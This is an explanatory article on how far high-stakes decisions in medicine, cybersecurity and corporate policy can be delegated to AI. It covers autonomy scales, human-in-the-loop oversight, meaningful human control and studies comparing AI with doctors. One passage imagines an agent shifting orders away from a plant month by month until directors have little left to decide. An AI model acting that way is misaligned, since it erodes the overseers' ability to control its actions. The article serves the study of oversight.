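# Limits on delegating high-stakes decisions to AI in medicine, security and high-level business policy

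## What it means to delegate a high-stakes decision

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting the system carry it out without a person approving that particular case. Doctors, security staff and company directors have mostly used software for decision support instead, where a program flags a shadow on a scan, a suspicious login or a loss-making product line, and a person decides what to do about it.

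AI agents have widened the choice of what to delegate. An agent plans steps toward a goal, uses other software to carry them out, and adjusts the plan as results come in. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, by Dinc and Ardic, describes how an agent managing a patient's blood thinners can retrieve the guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule. The hospital, the regulator and the patient should decide whether it should also place the order.

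As of December 2026, the best AI agents can do a good part of skilled office work, but not yet well enough to replace staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models regular tasks from their own research institute, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the top two scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

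People disagree about how much authority AI should have over high-stakes decisions. Some want a person to make the final decision, some would let AI decide alone wherever it outperforms people, and others would give AI more autonomy in steps, as its performance justifies it.

### Work, authority and accountability

Delegating a decision can transfer the work of reaching it, the authority to act on it and accountability for the result, together or separately. The work consists of gathering facts, weighing options and writing the order. Authority is the power to make the order take effect. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organization to explain the decision and bear its consequences. Legal liability is one form of accountability.

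Writers on AI define delegation differently. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, hold that delegating involves more than splitting a task into parts and handing them out, because the delegator also assigns responsibility and authority, which raises the question of who is accountable. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as the transfer of authority to execute a task. The narrower definition is often more useful in high-stakes settings because it marks the point at which a decision has real effects. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, applies the same distinction to hospitals, where a system that drafts a set of orders for a clinician to approve has much less agency than one that places an order itself.

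If an AI system drafts every prescription in a clinic and a doctor reads and signs each one, the system does nearly all of the work but the doctor keeps all of the authority. The arrangement is nearly reversed when a bank lets software block card payments under rules its staff wrote, because people did most of the thinking in advance and the software has the power to act on each payment.

Accountability can pass only between people and organizations, because software cannot bear consequences in any sense that would satisfy an injured patient or a shareholder. If a clinic lets an AI system sign prescriptions, a doctor who never saw them may still have to answer for them, or that duty may shift to the hospital or the developer. Someone remains accountable, although it can be hard to determine who.

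Delegating to a machine also differs from delegating to a colleague. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organization theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. An experienced pharmacist has a fairly narrow zone and will call the doctor about a strange dose. In current AI systems, Tomašev and colleagues argue, safety training and standing instructions set the zone, and the model complies with any request that does not break a hard rule. *Babysitting AI Agents* points out that agents also work from vague, incomplete instructions, which gives them more discretion over how to carry out a task. A person who delegates to an agent therefore hands over some of the interpretation of a request along with its execution, and can be less sure that the agent will question an odd one.

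### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) provides the most detailed recent scale for medicine, which has five levels. Renewing a blood-pressure prescription can illustrate them.

- **A0, informational support.** The system shows the doctor the patient's recent readings and current drugs.
- **A1, advisory decision support.** It recommends renewing the prescription, and the doctor writes it.
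- **A2, human-confirmed execution.** It prepares the prescription ready to send, and nothing goes out until the doctor approves it for this patient.
- **A3, bounded delegated action.** It sends the renewal itself, within limits that people set beforehand, and passes cases outside those limits to a doctor (a referral).
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management.** It manages the patient's blood pressure over months, changing the treatment as new readings arrive.

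The level depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person must authorize each case. Other features, such as how far ahead the system's actions reach or how strongly its output sways the doctor, describe a particular installation but don't determine its level. A level applies to one task paired with one action in a given workflow, not to a whole product. The same software might operate at A3 for renewing a drug and at A1 for changing its dose. Liu and Liu regard more autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a system.

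They mark two boundaries on the gradient. Between A1 and A2, the system begins to prepare things that can take effect, so a careless click can do harm. Between A2 and A3, people stop approving individual cases, and this "delegation boundary" is the more consequential of the two. Up to A2, a wrong output has to get past a person before it reaches the patient, but at A3 the patient may be the first person to see it. A hospital at A2 can evaluate how well the doctor and the system perform together, but at A3 it needs to know how well the system performs alone, including how well it recognizes the cases it should refer. People still exercise judgment at A3, but they do so earlier, when they write the system's scope of practice (the list of tasks, patients and situations in which it may act) and approve a whole class of cases that nobody has seen yet.

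The check on each case is already gone before A4. One could still argue that A4 is the larger step, because an adaptive system may take actions that nobody had in mind when they authorized it.

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also places the critical step at the level where advice gives way to delegated execution. Draft legislation posted by Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy on 24 November 2026 divides AI systems into classes at nearly the same point. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes these classes. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision. A "directive" system acts under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the case. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful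 review.

The draft is most helpful on a point that a five-level scale can leave vague, namely what an approval has to consist of before a system counts as A2. Under the Utah text, a licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific person before it reaches them, with the authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic lists five practices that would not qualify:

- spot checks on some cases and not others;
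- a look at the output once the patient already has it;
- confirmation merely that the software worked or that someone filled in every field;
- a default under which the output takes effect if no clinician objects;
- review under a caseload, a time limit or a shortage of facts that keeps the clinician from judging the individual case.

By this test, many arrangements that look like A2 on an organization chart are A3 in practice. But *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study of 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare agents, found that companies promote these systems as autonomous even though they work under near-total human oversight. That would put most of them at A2 or lower.

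The agreement among these schemes shows only that the people who classify systems agree, and it should not count as evidence about safety. Liu and Liu themselves call for independent tests of whether different assessors would assign the same system to the same level. In logistics, too, *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly treat decision authority as a continuum between people and software. The greatest influence there comes with authority to coordinate many parties' activities, rather than authority over a single task.

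### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, engineers and officials usually describe the same differences with older phrases. A person is "in the loop" when they approve each case, "on the loop" when they watch and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when they take no part in individual cases. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave the standard definitions for robotic weapons. In-the-loop weapons use force only on a human command, on-the-loop weapons act under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons act with no human input.

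A2 corresponds to a person in the loop. A3 and A4 can have a person on the loop or out of it, depending on whether anyone is watching and able to step in. One supervisor can follow only so many systems before fatigue and error set in. Human Rights Watch therefore classed an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to have any effect. It noted that even Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favored such weapons, accepted that an override achieves nothing if the operator simply approves whatever the system does.

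In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should stop using these phrases. He cites a 1965 review for NASA in which "human in the loop" worked well enough to sort simple control systems into two kinds. His first objection to its present use is that whether a person is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the loop includes steering and the choice to switch the system on, the driver is in the loop, but if it covers only speed and distance, the driver is on the loop. The same ambiguity affects the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside a piloted jet. The pilot "calls plays" and the aircraft carry them out. Some would say that pilot is on the loop, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person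 who only gives the initial order to be out of it.

DiNapoli also objects that the phrases set no threshold for the quality of human involvement and draw attention away from people's earlier role in designing a system. He would replace them with "meaningful human control", which requires that a system's actions respond to human reasons and trace back to a person who understands them.

Liu and Liu remove much of the first difficulty by naming the action precisely. Cruise control is at A3 for the action "brake when the car ahead slows", but the human is still the driver for the action "drive to work". The objection about quality is harder to answer, though Utah's list of inadequate reviews is one attempt. Phrases like "human in the loop" are still useful shorthand if the speaker says which action is meant and what the person can do.

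### What makes a decision high-stakes

The risk of delegating a decision depends on its impact as well as on the AI's level of autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* treats the two as separate axes and points out that tools with the same level of autonomy can differ greatly in impact. For example, one tool might summarize internal paperwork while another explains a consent form to a trial participant. Five properties of a decision largely determine its impact.

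Severity is how bad the outcome of a mistake can be. Reversibility is how far someone can undo it, and what that would take. Tomašev and colleagues would place stricter limits on authority over irreversible actions. They contrast drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), which covers machines that touch patients, goes further and makes recoverability a separate condition: people must be able to detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and its consequences must stay within bounds. Competence does not replace recoverability, so a robot that repositions patients in bed might perform very well in trials and still fail to qualify if nobody could stop it halfway through a bad lift.

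Time pressure is often a reason to delegate, because requiring approval from someone who cannot answer in time amounts to deciding not to act. Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that many countries already used defenses that respond automatically to incoming munitions, and that autonomy attracted militaries partly because it allowed faster responses.

Whether anyone can learn from an error depends on how soon it is noticed. A supervisor can halt a system after a few mistakes if they surface within minutes, but if they take years to surface, the system will have made many more decisions before anyone has reason to doubt it.

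The last property is whether one fault repeats across many cases. Suppose that 1,000 doctors each renew 100 prescriptions and each gets one wrong. That makes 1,000 errors, with many different causes, spread over all sorts of patients. A single system with the same 1% error rate also makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 renewals, but they may all have one cause, such as a missed interaction with a particular drug, and so fall on the people who take it. The error rates are identical and the risks are not. (Repetition has a good side too, as one repair can correct every future case.)

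The three decisions below, one from each sector, show how differently these properties can combine.

| | Renewing a blood-pressure prescription | Cutting a network off during a cyberattack | Closing a factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually mild, occasionally grave | From some lost work to a hospital without its records | Many livelihoods, and the suppliers who depend on the plant |
| Reversibility | Good: a doctor can change the drug | The connection returns quickly, the lost hours do not | Poor once workers and machines have gone |
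| Time available | Days | Minutes or less | Months |
| How soon an error shows | Often weeks or months | At once for a false alarm, perhaps much later for a missed attack | Years, if ever |
| Repetition of one fault | Very likely | Likely where many organizations use the same software | Limited, unless one model ranks every plant |

Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a Utah pilot that has let an AI system take part in prescription renewals since January 2026. Delegating renewals can be riskier than their severity alone suggests, because an error may be repeated many times before its effects show. High blood pressure, for example, seldom causes symptoms, and some of the drugs for it call for periodic blood tests. A system that overlooked those tests could renew the wrong drug for many people before anyone noticed a pattern.

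In the cyberattack, time is the strongest argument for delegation, because malicious software can spread while an analyst is still reading the alert. But isolating one laptop is much less disruptive than disconnecting an entire hospital, so an organization could allow the first at A3 while keeping the second at A2. The drawback is that the attack can continue while the system waits for an answer.

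A board has plenty of time to deliberate over a factory closure, so requiring human approval adds little burden, and it is worthwhile because a closure is hard to reverse. It is difficult to show afterward that either the directors or a machine chose well, because nobody can observe what the plant would have earned had it stayed open. Formal approval may also come too late to matter much. An agent with authority to allocate orders among plants could move work away from one of them month by month, each time by a small and reversible amount, until the directors had little left to decide.

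## The case for keeping the final decision with a person

Supporters of this position would let AI do much of the work on a high-stakes decision but would go no further than A2, where a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. They include medical associations, campaigners against autonomous weapons and some writers on management. Their reasons differ, and only some would still hold if AI became more accurate than the people it advises.

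### Medicine

The American Medical Association (AMA), which convenes more than 190 state and specialty medical societies, uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence". Its *Augmented intelligence in medicine* explains that the term emphasizes an assistive role, in which software enhances human intelligence rather than replacing it. Neither the AMA nor most doctors are hostile to the technology. In the AMA's 2026 survey, more than 80% of physicians reported using AI at work, double the share in 2023, and more than three-quarters said it improves their ability to care for patients.

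In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, not an "autonomous decision-maker". They cover insurers as well as clinics. The AMA opposes letting software replace physician review when a health plan decides whether to pay for a treatment, and it wants plans to disclose the clinical logic and data behind each denial. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* calls this a human-in-the-loop policy, in which a physician makes the final decision. Texas already has a similar law. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* says the law requires a qualified human reviewer to make any finding that care is not medically necessary and lets the state audit health plans' algorithms.

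The fullest statement of the doctors' case is the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework published in August 2026. The AMA accepts that doctors will lose some tasks to software, but argues that they should keep a set of responsibilities. These include clinical judgment, which means weighing evidence and competing risks in light of one patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, drew the same distinction in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. Asked about evidence that AI rivals doctors at tasks such as diagnosis, he said that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practicing medicine.

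It is less clear how much autonomy a second AMA framework, from October, would allow. It covers AI agents that perform clinical functions, and its principle is that they must be supported by evidence and continue to perform well, according to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026). It includes four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. An organization that wanted a doctor to approve every action would have less need for these questions. The AMA may be willing to accept A3 for some routine functions while requiring A2 wherever judgment matters. If so, its disagreement with people who would grant autonomy in steps is mostly about where the steps should end.

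The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, also holds in its 2024 position paper that AI should complement clinicians' reasoning and decisions, not replace them.

Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, predicts that physicians aided by AI will provide the best tier of care. The word "tier" leaves room for other patients to be treated by AI with little or no involvement from a doctor, perhaps because they cannot find or afford one.

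There is good evidence for part of Wachter's view. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) describes a randomized trial of mammography in more than 100,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found about 30% more breast cancers than those without it. In a trial at 15 clinics in Nairobi, covering nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians who could consult an AI tool made fewer errors of diagnosis and treatment. But both trials compared aided clinicians with unaided ones, so neither tested whether aided doctors also do better than AI working alone, as they must to be the best tier.

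### Force, public life and business

The demand for human control is strictest for decisions to kill. The Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity* called for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing in part that machines lack the compassion that can stop a soldier from killing civilians.

Pope Leo XIV extended the demand beyond weapons when he addressed AI scientists on 30 October 2026. He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, October 2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. However, oversight is a looser requirement than approval of each case, so a supervisor on the loop might satisfy the pope's wording and still fall short of what the AMA adopted in June.

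In business, the argument depends on what a company is for. Fast Company's *Boards of directors have critical new responsibilities in the AI era* responds to two technology executives who expect AI to do their job. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet has called the role of chief executive "one of the easier things" for AI to handle, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he would be embarrassed if another large company put an AI in charge before his own did. According to the article, both assume something like the economist Milton Friedman's view that a business exists to maximize shareholder returns within a limited set of social norms. If that is the goal, running a company means finding the best strategy, and a good enough program could do it.

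The management theorist Peter Drucker saw the company as a social institution that needs profit to survive, as a person needs oxygen, but does not exist to make a profit. In his view, an algorithm can compare ways of reaching a goal but cannot decide which goals are worth pursuing. Choosing between Friedman's view and Drucker's is itself a decision about goals, so the article concludes that at least one part of leadership must stay human.

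This is doubtful as a claim about ability, since a current language model can write a reasoned case for either view and will pick one if asked. The argument works better as a claim about authority, because a company's owners and workers have no reason to regard a model's choice of purpose as binding on them. Even then, it covers only part of what boards do. A decision to close a factory depends on what the company owes its workers, but also on forecasts of demand and cost, and Drucker's view does not require a person to make those forecasts.

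### Four arguments for a human decider

Four separate arguments support these positions, and people often run them together.

One reason to keep the final decision with a person is that a person can see context the system never received. A doctor renewing a blood-pressure drug may notice that the patient is unsteady on her feet, or learn that she has been skipping pills to save money, and these facts may not be in her record. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, makes this case against fully autonomous medical AI. Its main example is AMIE, a Google system that outperformed primary care physicians on 30 of 32 criteria for a diagnostic conversation. The conversations were text-only, with unlimited time and no real patients.

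That example dates from January 2024, and many of the limits it illustrates came from what AMIE had access to, which developers can change. The commentary's other main evidence is a Stanford study in which a team combining the best AI agent for each subtask reached 67.7% diagnostic accuracy, while a team of weaker but better integrated agents reached 77.4%. Because the study compared two AI systems, it shows that good components can make a poor system, but not that a doctor should decide. Doctors also miss context. Topol describes visits that last a few minutes, with the doctor typing and making little eye contact, and a doctor in that position may have hardly more information about the patient than the software has.

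Another argument is that a second judge catches errors, though this depends on the judge being independent. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer will probably make different mistakes from the AI, so a disagreement between them is a useful warning. Seeing the answer first can make the radiologist more likely to agree with it, an effect called automation bias that experiments on human review have found. The second judge could also be another AI system instead of a person, but two models that learned from similar data may well miss the same errors.

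The third argument concerns what decision-makers owe the people they affect. Someone who loses a leg, a job or their insurance coverage can reasonably expect an explanation from a person who can reconsider the decision and bear its consequences. Whyte made this kind of complaint about insurers, saying that doctors and patients are left "in the dark" when a plan uses AI to deny care and does not explain why.

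But a person can answer for a decision without making it. A hospital that lets software renew prescriptions at A3 could name a medical director to explain and correct the software's errors, although it can be hard to say who is fairly to blame for a harm that nobody foresaw. The argument supports human approval of every case only if people are also entitled to another person's attention before something grave happens to them. Many would accept that for killing or imprisonment, and perhaps for withdrawing life support, but few would insist on it for a repeat prescription.

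Finally, skills and institutions decay when nobody uses them. In its August framework, the AMA asks the profession to preserve "independent clinical expertise" so that doctors can still exercise judgment and supervise the technology. A doctor who has not set a dose unaided for ten years is poorly prepared to check software that sets doses. Boards face a similar danger. Fast Company points out that AI tools come with built-in assumptions, for example about whether customers are a source of data or parties to a relationship, and that directors who never examine these questions will end up adopting someone else's answers. It recommends that boards ask for a short statement of those assumptions before approving any major AI tool.

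Opponents of human review also cite deskilling. Axios reports that an August 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA*, co-written by former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel, warns that AI is eroding doctors' skills and argues that keeping people in the loop may worsen care. Both sides may be right that doctors are losing skills. A doctor who only approves what the software proposes gets little practice at deciding, so A2 could erode skill nearly as much as A3. The argument therefore supports having doctors decide some cases on their own, as practice, more than having them sign off on every case.

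### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give a more exact account of what control requires. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own, and adapt it into two conditions for a system to be under human control.

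- **Tracking.** The system's behavior responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation it is in.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose an 82-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat takes a blood thinner to prevent a stroke. An AI agent reviews her record and recommends continuing the full dose. The record doesn't show that she has fallen twice this month, which makes a serious bleed more likely, or that she has told her daughter she fears a bleed more than a stroke. These facts might not change the right answer, but her doctor would want to weigh them.

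The system fails the tracking condition if those facts could not have changed its recommendation. Its designers presumably wanted it to respect patients' wishes and avoid foreseeable bleeding, but those reasons do not affect what it does in this case. A doctor who talks to the patient before approving the dose can take them into account. The system could also do so if it were redesigned to ask every patient about falls and preferences, and to refer the case to a doctor when the answers support different decisions.

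Tracing depends on what the people involved understand and whether they accept responsibility. Suppose the doctor approves 200 recommendations in an afternoon without knowing that the agent has no information about falls. She is in the loop, but she lacks the understanding that tracing requires. A medical director might meet the condition without seeing this patient's case if he knew about the gap, wrote the agent's scope of practice around it and accepted that patients could hold him to account.

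Human approval of each case is therefore neither sufficient for meaningful human control nor always necessary. The two conditions rule out many arrangements in which a person formally decides, and they would allow some at A3, so they only partly support stopping at A2. They also set no threshold for how many reasons a system must track or how well the responsible person must understand it, so two hospitals could apply them in good faith and reach different verdicts.

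### If AI became more accurate than people

The argument from error-checking is the most vulnerable to progress in AI, because reviewers introduce errors as well as correcting them. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 80% of its errors but also spoils 1% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 20 errors. The reviewer corrects 16 and adds about 10, leaving about 14, so review helps. If the system improves until it is wrong in only 0.2% of cases and the reviewer's rates stay the same, review raises the number of errors from 2 to about 10.

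More generally, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

The figures above give a break-even error rate of about 1.2%. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, so review could still be worthwhile beyond that point if the reviewer caught the dangerous errors and introduced only trivial ones.

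The argument from context would weaken more slowly. A system can be more accurate than a person on average and still do worse in some identifiable group of cases, such as patients who cannot describe their symptoms. A person should keep deciding those cases while that remains true. This supports good rules for referring such cases to a person, but it does not support requiring human approval in cases where the system does better. The argument would no longer hold if the system received the same context as the doctor and used it better.

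Decision-makers' obligations to the people they affect do not depend on a machine's accuracy. If a patient has a right to an answer from a person, she has that right even when the machine is rarely wrong. The same holds for the view that a person should decide before anyone is killed or imprisoned. Greater accuracy would change how many extra errors result from honoring such a right. If insisting on a human decision meant 8 more errors in every 1,000 cases, as in the example above, those errors would harm people. Supporters might think that acceptable in a criminal trial and not in a cancer clinic, but they would have to say so and justify the number of extra errors.

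If an AI system outperformed doctors, the decay of their skills would still matter, but for a different reason. A hospital would need people who could notice when the system had gone wrong and take over during an outage. That might require some doctors to practise regularly without the system, much as pilots rehearse emergencies they seldom meet. The case for keeping decisions with a company's board is different because directors choose the company's aims as well as exercise skill. Even if they handed every forecast to a more accurate machine, they would still have to decide what the company owes its workers and customers, which they cannot work out from better forecasts.

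## The case for letting AI decide alone where it does better

Some doctors and investors expect AI to be more accurate than physicians at parts of medicine within a few years, if it isn't already. They think a rule requiring human approval would then harm patients. They would let AI act alone, at A3 or above, wherever it does better than both a doctor alone and a doctor using AI. Similar arguments in defense and cybersecurity rely more on speed than on accuracy, and those in business rely on consistency.

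### The argument in JAMA

The medical case appears most fully in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), the August opinion piece in *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They reject Robert Wachter's ranking, in which doctors aided by AI provide the best care and AI alone is medicine's "economy class". After reviewing research published since January 2024, they argue roughly as follows:

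1. AI already matches or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. Once AI alone is consistently better than people alone at a task, adding a person lowers its performance. (They rely here on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments.)
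3. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who depend on it lose skill.
4. AI alone will therefore probably provide the best care at these tasks, and it will be ready for use in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

Some proponents of letting AI decide alone make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' summary for clinicians, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

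Different studies tested different systems on different tasks, but a patient needs one system that can do several tasks in a row. If a system gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. Doctors' errors compound in the same way, so this doesn't favor either side, but it is a reason to compare AI with doctors over whole visits.

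According to epocrates, Emanuel and his co-authors dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is defensible, since poor results from an older model are weak evidence about newer ones, though findings that favored an older model probably still hold. But dismissing studies for this reason makes the argument hard to refute, because almost any published study will have tested models that have since been replaced.

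### Three studies in which AI beat doctors

The evidence on gathering information comes mainly from Google's AMIE system. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), trained actors playing patients consulted both AMIE and a primary care physician by text chat, in random order. The preprint covered 149 scenarios and the journal version 159. Specialist physicians rated the consultations.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote the specialists' ratings in a reply to critics, which Wachter published as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). The specialists rated AMIE favorably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the physicians. AMIE also did better at asking about symptoms elsewhere in the body (88% to 35%) and about medication history (68% to 45%).

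Text chat suits a language model much better than it suits a doctor, who may type slowly and rarely consults that way. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* warns against treating its study as representative of usual practice. Still, asking every patient about every drug mostly takes thoroughness, and software can do it without getting tired or running late.

The main evidence on diagnosis comes from case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as puzzles for experts. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on 377 of these. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of cases and in its top ten in 84%. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the *JAMA* piece compares the 60% with 15.9% for 20 internists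 on a subset of 302 cases.

Those internists took part in an earlier experiment at Google, not in the o3 study. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) describes how two internists read each case and listed possible diagnoses without help, then tried again with either a search engine or a language model. Buckley and colleagues report that these doctors scored 24% when they could search, so the 15.9% is probably their score without help. The 302 cases are also not a true subset of o3's, because more than 50 of them date from 2013 and 2014, before o3's earliest case. Against the fairer figure of 24%, o3 still did more than twice as well.

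Microsoft's study came closer to the way doctors work, since they seldom receive all the facts at once. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 of the journal's cases into a step-by-step exercise:

- The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient.
- It can then ask questions or order tests, and a second model with access to the full case file supplies only the answers or results requested.
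- Each test adds to a running bill, at prices from a large US health system.
- When the doctor or system commits to a diagnosis, a third model grades it against the published one.

Microsoft's "orchestrator" makes one language model play the roles of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. The orchestrator asked about that before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795. Without the orchestrator, the model o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

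Twenty-one generalist physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, tried the 56 newest cases. They were right 19.9% of the time, at an average of $2,963 per case, and the best reached 41%. The orchestrator running on o3 was right in 79.9% of all 304 cases, at $2,396 each, and in 85.5% when several simulated panels ran in parallel at a higher cost. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports a smaller margin for the tool Microsoft presented in October 2026, which was more than twice as accurate as general physicians.

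The 21 physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which may have lowered their scores. Nori and colleagues defend the ban on the grounds that the cases are available online, so a search could have turned up the answers. The ban probably explains only a small part of the gap. The Google internists improved by about 8 percentage points when they could search, if 15.9% was their unaided score.

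The lack of specialists matters more, because a family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether AI should be compared with one physician or a hospital team. The cases have known answers because doctors eventually solved them, often with many tests and help from several departments. The studies therefore don't show that AI outperforms a good hospital, but they do show that it outperforms a lone generalist on hard cases, which is important for patients who can't see anyone else.

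In a later version of their work, Buckley and colleagues gave their AI system doctors' summary letters about 72 patients referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research program for people whose illness nobody has been able to identify. In 46 cases, the system named the specific diagnosis or gene that the network had confirmed or suggested. It did so for 13 of the 26 patients whose diagnosis came from the network's own evaluation.

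### Simulated cases and real patients

The most common objection is that the evidence for AI comes from tidy cases that a person prepared. Eric Topol said the claim in the *JAMA* piece "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) quotes Topol and reports that Emanuel agrees that real-world studies are needed.

The o3 results show how much the preparation matters. When Buckley and colleagues revealed cases in stages, o3's list of diagnoses included the correct one only 27% of the time after the first event. The Microsoft exercise avoids some of this problem by making the AI ask for information, but all of its patients had illnesses notable enough to publish, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the orchestrator would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. In an ordinary clinic, a system that is good at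 spotting rare diseases could do harm by looking for them too often.

AMIE has since been tested with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). One hundred adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days beforehand. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it, but none met the criteria for stopping. Supervisors made remarks to patients on three occasions, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The doctor at the appointment then received the transcript.

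Eight weeks later, reviewers used the records of 98 patients to establish each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 56% of cases and included it in its list in 90%. Physicians rated AMIE's work and the doctors' work without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

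That result is much closer to a tie than the simulated consultations were. The comparison was uneven, because the doctors could examine the patients and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. In addition, 52 of the 98 final diagnoses rested on a clinician's judgment without a confirming test, so in those cases AMIE could be right only by agreeing with a clinician. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and it had no comparison group of patients who did not use AMIE, so it supports further trials more than it supports delegation.

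Wachter accepts that AI will often beat doctors when it has a curated set of facts, but points out that patients usually don't know which facts matter. He cites a 2026 Oxford study in which AI did substantially worse at diagnosis with prompts from laypeople than with written vignettes. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople were passing on someone else's symptoms. A participant who read about the worst headache of a person's life might tell the AI about a "bad headache", but the person with the headache probably wouldn't describe it that way.

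They are right about the design, though real patients also leave things out, such as the pills they have been skipping. Their better evidence is a study of 461 real visits in which an AI system questioned patients online and recommended treatment. They report that its recommendations were better than those of the physicians, who saw the same patients and had access to the AI's recommendations. But the physicians may not always have looked at them. In the Boston trial, doctors reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they had no chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary.

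### Whether better decisions make patients healthier

Sumant Ranji, a physician, raises a different problem in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. People who work on hospital quality have measured processes for decades, such as whether a doctor followed a guideline, and have learned that improving them does not necessarily make patients healthier. Most of the studies in the *JAMA* piece measure processes. Ranji's example is a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect the main clinical outcome, treatment failure.

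Supporters of autonomous AI could reply in two ways. First, the Kenyan trial tested clinicians with an AI adviser, the arrangement that Emanuel and his co-authors expect to underperform, and the clinicians may have disregarded good advice. Second, many illnesses in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does, so better decisions would change the outcome for only a few patients, and only a very large trial could detect the difference.

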